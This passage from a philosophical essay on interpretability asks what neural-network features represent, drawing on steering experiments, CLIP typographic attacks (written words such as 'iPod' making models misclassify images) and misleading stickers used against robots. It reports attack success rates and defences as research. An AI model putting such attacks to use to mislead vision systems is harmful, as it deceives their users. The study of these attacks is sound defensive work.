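Most of these interventions push a model into states it would not otherwise enter, so a feature that has a large effect under intervention can have a very small one in normal use. Suppose the rise of 5 in the logit of "bridge" came from clamping the feature at 10 times its ordinary maximum, and that the rise is proportional to the clamp. At its ordinary maximum, the feature would raise the logit by only 0.5, and the probability would go from 0.001 to about 0.0016, a change too small for anyone reading the output to notice.

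The relation need not be proportional either. Language models usually rescale their activations before the next layer processes them, so a very large addition along one direction shrinks everything else. The output may then change partly because other information has been lost. The autoencoder's features are also never negative, so the negative clamp under which Sonnet ignored the misspelling set the feature to a value the autoencoder could never assign it.

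Lindsey describes the effect of steering Opus 4.1 at high strengths as "brain damage". Steered with the direction for vegetables, the model lost its sense of identity and wrote that fruits and vegetables were good for it. Steered with the direction for dust, it reported a faint speck of dust. These failures resemble the most famous result of the clamping experiment, Sonnet's claim to be the Golden Gate Bridge, which may be better evidence of how a model behaves when steered too strongly than of what the feature represents. Lederman and Mahowald found that, in 29% of trials at one setting, Qwen said it felt as though it had hands.

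Switching a feature off where it is normally active, as Liu and Deng do, is a milder change, as is replacing its value on one passage with its value on another. These tests show more about what the feature does in ordinary use, though for the bridge feature the effect would still be a change in text.

### Effects outside text

The monkeys' alarm calls connect with leopards because a monkey that responds wrongly may get eaten. Sonnet's output about the bridge has no comparable consequence. A user could have followed Golden Gate Claude's suggestion to spend $10 driving across the bridge, but the user's understanding of English would have connected those words to it.

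Suppose instead that engineers trained a network to fly a delivery drone by rewarding it for reaching the right place, and that clamping its bridge feature sends the drone to the Golden Gate Bridge. In this case, researchers could test whether the feature represents the bridge or mentions of the bridge by putting up a large sign with the bridge's name in a car park along the way. The drone might stop at the sign if the feature represents mentions, but if it represents the bridge, the drone should fly on, and should keep searching if there is only water at the expected spot.

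The distality problem remains in this case, because the network's immediate outputs are commands to the motors. But the engineers rewarded the network when the drone reached the bridge, rather than for issuing particular commands. A command that usually worked went unrewarded when the wind blew the drone off course, so the success that shaped the network depended on where the bridge was. Giving a language model control of a drone after training would therefore not solve the problem. Clamping its bridge feature might send the drone to the right place, but if the model had learned only from text, its later layers would still respond to the feature as they do because that response had helped the model predict words.

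## Errors, fictional characters and what counts as a misfire

If the drone stopped at the sign instead of flying on to the bridge, it would have made a mistake by the standard its engineers trained it to meet. Many philosophers hold that a state can't represent anything unless it could get something wrong. Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* adds this possibility of error to the two usual conditions, that a state carries information and that the system uses it. So if there is a fact about what a feature represents, there should also be a fact about which of its activations are misfires.

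Correlations don't determine which responses are errors. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp Part I* gives the example of a brain state that is active for pictures of Halle Berry and also for pictures of an impersonator. The response to the impersonator seems like an error, and it is one if the state represents only Halle Berry. But the state is at least as good a sign of "Halle Berry or an impersonator", and if it represents that, the response is correct. Misfires could help us choose between labels only if we could recognise them before choosing a label.

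### The meerkat and the iPod

CLIP's responses to writing are the best-known candidates for misfires. Alec Radford, who developed CLIP at OpenAI, noticed that it was learning to read and suggested trying to mislead it with words. In one example from Goh and colleagues, the word "iPod" appears eight times over a picture of a meerkat. When CLIP chose among the categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, it gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%.

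Goh and colleagues call this a typographic attack. They measured how often it works by adding text to 1,000 ImageNet photographs, changing about 7 to 8% of the pixels. The word "trash" made CLIP choose "waste container" in 95.4% of cases, and "shark" made it choose "great white shark" in 62.2%. A string of dollar signs made it choose "piggy bank" in 36.4%.

Handwritten words can also make models misidentify objects. In *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) photographed objects beside sticky notes with unrelated words on them, such as a clock with a note reading "taxi". Each model had to choose either the object's name or the written word as the label for the photo. Across 99 models that match images with text, accuracy was on average 26 percentage points lower than when the researchers covered the writing. The accuracy of one of OpenAI's CLIP models fell from 99% to 34%. GPT-4o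 and Claude Sonnet 4, two larger models from 2024 and 2025, dropped by only about 3 and 8 points, respectively.

Suppose that CLIP labeled the meerkat picture "iPod" because of a feature that responds both to pictures of iPods and to the written word. If the feature represents the device, its response is an error, since the picture shows no iPod. If it represents mentions and depictions of iPods, the response is correct, because the word appears in the picture eight times. The response is also correct if the feature represents a list of pixel patterns that includes the shapes of those letters. We can call the response a misfire only if we have already decided that the feature represents the device, so the response isn't evidence that it does. It isn't evidence against this either, because a feature that represents iPods can respond in error when no iPod is present.

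A wrong classification also doesn't imply that a feature misfired. OpenAI traces the piggy-bank attack to a "finance" neuron that responds to both piggy banks and dollar signs. If the neuron represents finance, it responds correctly to dollar signs on a picture of a dog. The mistake comes afterwards, when a classifier that researchers fitted to CLIP's neurons counts that response as evidence of a piggy bank.

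CLIP also keeps information about the object. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the activations at each layer to identify the object in a picture and the word the researchers had written on it. Information about the object built up gradually, while information about the word rose sharply in the second half of the network. By the last layer, the probes identified the word more than 99% of the time. The researchers then switched off a small set of attention heads that pass on information about writing. This improved accuracy on pictures with misleading words by up to 22 points and reduced it by less than one point on ordinary pictures from the same collection. The attack seems to work because the word outweighs the information about the object, which is still present.

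### What the captions reward

Realists think there is a fact about what a feature represents, regardless of our purposes. They can reply that training sets the standard for what counts as a misfire. On this view, if training selected a feature because it responded to iPods, the feature represents iPods even when it responds to something else.

Such a standard can explain even very frequent errors. Artiga and Sebastián describe droneflies, harmless insects that predators avoid because they look like honeybees. Suppose 40 of every 100 insects that look like bees are bees and 60 are droneflies, and a certain state in the predator's brain becomes active for 60% of each. It will then be active for 24 bees and 36 droneflies, so most of its activations come from harmless insects. Artiga and Sebastián still think the state represents bees or something dangerous, because otherwise we couldn't explain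 why the predator avoids the insects. The state could instead represent "bee-looking things", which would make all 60 responses correct, much as a mention-level label does for the iPod response. Artiga and Sebastián find this plausible only for simple predators, since people can evidently think about both bees and things that look like bees.

CLIP's training gives a different result, because it rewarded matching pictures with captions, and a caption may well repeat a word in the picture. In *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, Lin, He and colleagues (2023) examined LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion pictures with captions. About 55% of the pictures contained writing, and about 61% of the captions for those pictures repeated at least one of the words. OpenAI trained the original CLIP on a different collection, and LAION-2B's makers used OpenAI's CLIP to decide which pairs to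 keep, which probably favoured pictures with writing. But Lin and colleagues also trained new CLIP models on different parts of LAION-2B, and the models trained on captions that repeated the writing readily learned to spot text. Those models also lost most of their ability to match pictures with descriptions in other tests.

A predator that avoids a dronefly misses a meal, but CLIP's loss usually goes down when it matches the word "iPod" in a picture with a caption containing "iPod". Responding to the word is therefore often a success by the standard of CLIP's training.

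The training standard can still find fault with how strongly CLIP responds. Suppose a batch contains one caption about an iPod and one about a meerkat, and that for pictures like this one, the iPod caption is the real one 70% of the time. If the model gives that caption a probability of $q$, its average loss is

$$-0.7\log q - 0.3\log(1-q)$$

The expected loss is lowest, at about 0.61, when $q$ is 0.7. When $q$ is 0.955, it is about 0.96, so a response that confident would be a mistake. The mistake would be about how often people write each kind of caption, and a model could correct it without learning anything about iPods.

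CLIP can correctly match images with text even when the text refers to nothing. *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, a 2022 study of CLIP's image network, found that CLIP could match pictures of nonsense strings with the same strings as text, although it had probably never seen them. It could also match a picture of the word "playground" with a photograph of a playground.

Not all realists would count the iPod response as an error, even if training had selected the feature for responding to iPods. As Harding notes, some defenders of function-based theories, including Neander, usually deny that a state misrepresents when the system is working properly in an unusual environment. That could apply here, because a meerkat covered in brand names is very unusual.

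### Whose mistake is it?

On Egan's deflationary view, states are accurate or inaccurate only relative to a gloss that someone has chosen for a purpose. Assigning content lets a theorist separate a system's accurate runs from its mistakes, which is useful because we usually describe the ability we want to explain as getting something right. For example, someone who uses CLIP to sort photographs of animals can label the feature "iPod" and count its response to the meerkat picture as a mistake, while someone who wants to find pictures containing brand names can label the same feature "mentions and depictions of iPods" and count the response as correct.

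Hufe and colleagues make a similar choice. They found that adding words to photographs of skin reduced a cancer-detection model's accuracy by up to 22 points, and doctors would call that a failure. They recommend their altered models for applications where the danger of misleading text outweighs the benefit of being able to read. In other applications, that ability could be an advantage.

Harding's test for misrepresentation also depends on a task. A researcher first fits probes that read a property, such as which animal a picture shows, from the activations. The researcher then changes the activations so that these probes' outputs move closer to the truth while the outputs of probes for other properties stay roughly the same. For example, if a probe's probability for "meerkat" rises from 0.002 to 0.5 on a picture of a meerkat, its distance from the truth falls from 6.2 to 0.69, measured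 by $-\log p$ like the loss on a token. If this correction improves the system's performance on the task as expected, the original activations misrepresented the animal.

The experiment by Hufe and colleagues is a rough version of this test, although they removed information about the writing instead of correcting information about the object. The model got better at naming objects, so something had been wrong relative to that task. We would expect no improvement if the task were to match the picture with a caption about iPods. Harding accepts that what counts as an error is relative to a task, and stipulates the task to avoid settling how a model's states could refer to the world.

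Realists object that this makes the error ours and not the system's. Steve Petersen, who co-wrote *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp Part I*, compares a language model that writes that the earth is flat to a false sentence in Wikipedia, which misrepresents the world only through its readers. By its own standard, the model may be predicting the next tokens well. Petersen was looking for a kind of error that doesn't depend on an interpreter.

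People do seem to make errors by their own standards. In the Stroop test, they name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour, such as "green" in red ink. They tend to slow down and make more mistakes, but they can notice a mistake and correct it. Goh and colleagues found that CLIP, which can't take longer over a difficult picture, had a very high error rate on a version of this test.

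Egan can accept the complaint, since she doesn't claim that a mistake belongs to the system independently of a gloss. One reader of her precis objects that before theorists look for the causes of an ability, they already describe it as, for instance, catching prey, so their purposes shape the whole theory. Egan replies that this description doesn't make the explanation of the ability representational. An explanation of the meerkat result would include the captions CLIP learned from and the attention heads that pass on the writing, but it wouldn't need to classify the result as an error.

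For CLIP, this is more convincing than the realist's account, because the response we want to call a mistake isn't one by the standard of CLIP's training. The realist has a better case with models that learn to answer questions about pictures. Westerhoff and colleagues asked such models, "What entity is depicted in the image?" If training penalised wrong answers to questions like this, then answering "taxi" for a clock is a failure by the standard of that training, but it is a failure of the whole model. The researchers tested several versions of LLaVA, an open model built on one of OpenAI's CLIP image networks. A version with a small language model chose the right object in 58% of the pictures with misleading words, and one with a much larger language model did so in 85%. The same kind of response in the image network may therefore lead to a wrong answer in one system and a right answer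 in another.

### What could the Spider-Man neuron get wrong?

CLIP's most famous neuron, which responds to Spider-Man, raises a different problem. Spider-Man doesn't exist, so nothing in the world corresponds to the neuron as the bridge corresponds to the bridge feature. Photographs of Spider-Man show people in costume, and the drawings come from artists who had seen other drawings.

One option is that the neuron represents a fictional character. Some philosophers hold that such characters exist as abstract things that authors create, much as they create plots. But an abstract thing reflects no light and can reach CLIP only through what people draw, film and write. Another option is that the neuron represents the Spider-Man comics and films, which are real and do cause pixels. This would explain why it also responds to the villains in them, as Goh and colleagues report. The authors themselves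 prefer to think of such neurons as responding to topics. These options disagree about which responses are errors:

| What the neuron represents | Spider-Man in costume | A villain from the comics | A garden spider |
|---|---|---|---|
| The character | correct | error | error |
| The comics and films | correct | correct | error |
| A topic that includes spiders | correct | correct | correct |

The topic fits the feature's responses best, but partly because it allows so few errors. We would have to decide in advance what belongs to the topic, as we would with a list of input patterns, or no response could count as an error.

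A reader of the LessWrong discussion suggests treating Santa Claus as a cultural idea. Someone who thinks Santa is green and furry will make bad predictions about what other people say about him, so people can be wrong about Santa even though he doesn't exist. Similarly, a model that associated Spider-Man with a green cape would match pictures and captions badly. But the model would be wrong about what people draw and write, which is what a mention-level label refers to.

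The neuron could represent something even though Spider-Man isn't real. People can think about him, and Goh and colleagues mention later work by Quiroga's group that found a human neuron for *Star Wars*. Any theory of content has to account for fiction, for example by treating the idea of Spider-Man as built from ideas of real things such as men, spiders and costumes.

The example of Spider-Man weakens the argument from responses to several formats. If a feature responds to a photograph, a drawing and the written name of the bridge, we can infer that the bridge is their common subject. The same reasoning works equally well for Spider-Man, who doesn't exist. Responses to several formats can show that the inputs share a subject, but we know only from other sources that one subject is a bridge in California and the other is a comic-book character.

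Someone who holds that these features represent things in the world can reply that content depends partly on the environment, so the bridge feature refers to something and the Spider-Man neuron doesn't. That may be true, but then the difference comes from the world and the history of the texts and pictures, and responses to both images and words don't establish it.

### Errors that would favour one label

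Another reader of the discussion proposes that mistaking a cow for a horse at night is an error only if it leads to bad predictions, such as about what a torch would reveal. Researchers could test this on the meerkat picture by having CLIP choose between the captions "an iPod" and "a meerkat with the word 'iPod' written over it". If CLIP preferred the second, the original classification would reflect the choice of categories more than a confusion between words and devices. They could also ask a question-answering model whether the object in the picture plays music, and test whether the iPod feature influences the answer. A "yes" caused by the feature would suggest that the model uses the feature as a sign that the device is there, which a mention-level label wouldn't lead us to expect.

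A third reader asks whether later selection could define error. Suppose you see a cow at night and tell a friend it was a horse. The friend points out that it had horns, and your "horse" state stops responding to cows at night. The correction gives a reason to call the earlier response a malfunction. Researchers could test CLIP by continuing to train it in the same way and seeing whether its response to writing fades. Lin and colleagues' results suggest that the response would persist as long as captions kept repeating the words in pictures.

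The outcome might be different for a robot. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) uses stickers with printed words to mislead household robots that rely on CLIP. Suppose engineers trained such a robot further, including its image network, and rewarded it only for bringing the right object. If a feature stopped responding to the word "cup" on a sticker but still responded to cups, and the robot used it to find them, this would favour the label "cup" over "mentions and depictions of cups". If the feature kept responding to both, and later parts of the network stopped using it when there was only a sticker, "mentions and depictions of cups" would fit better.
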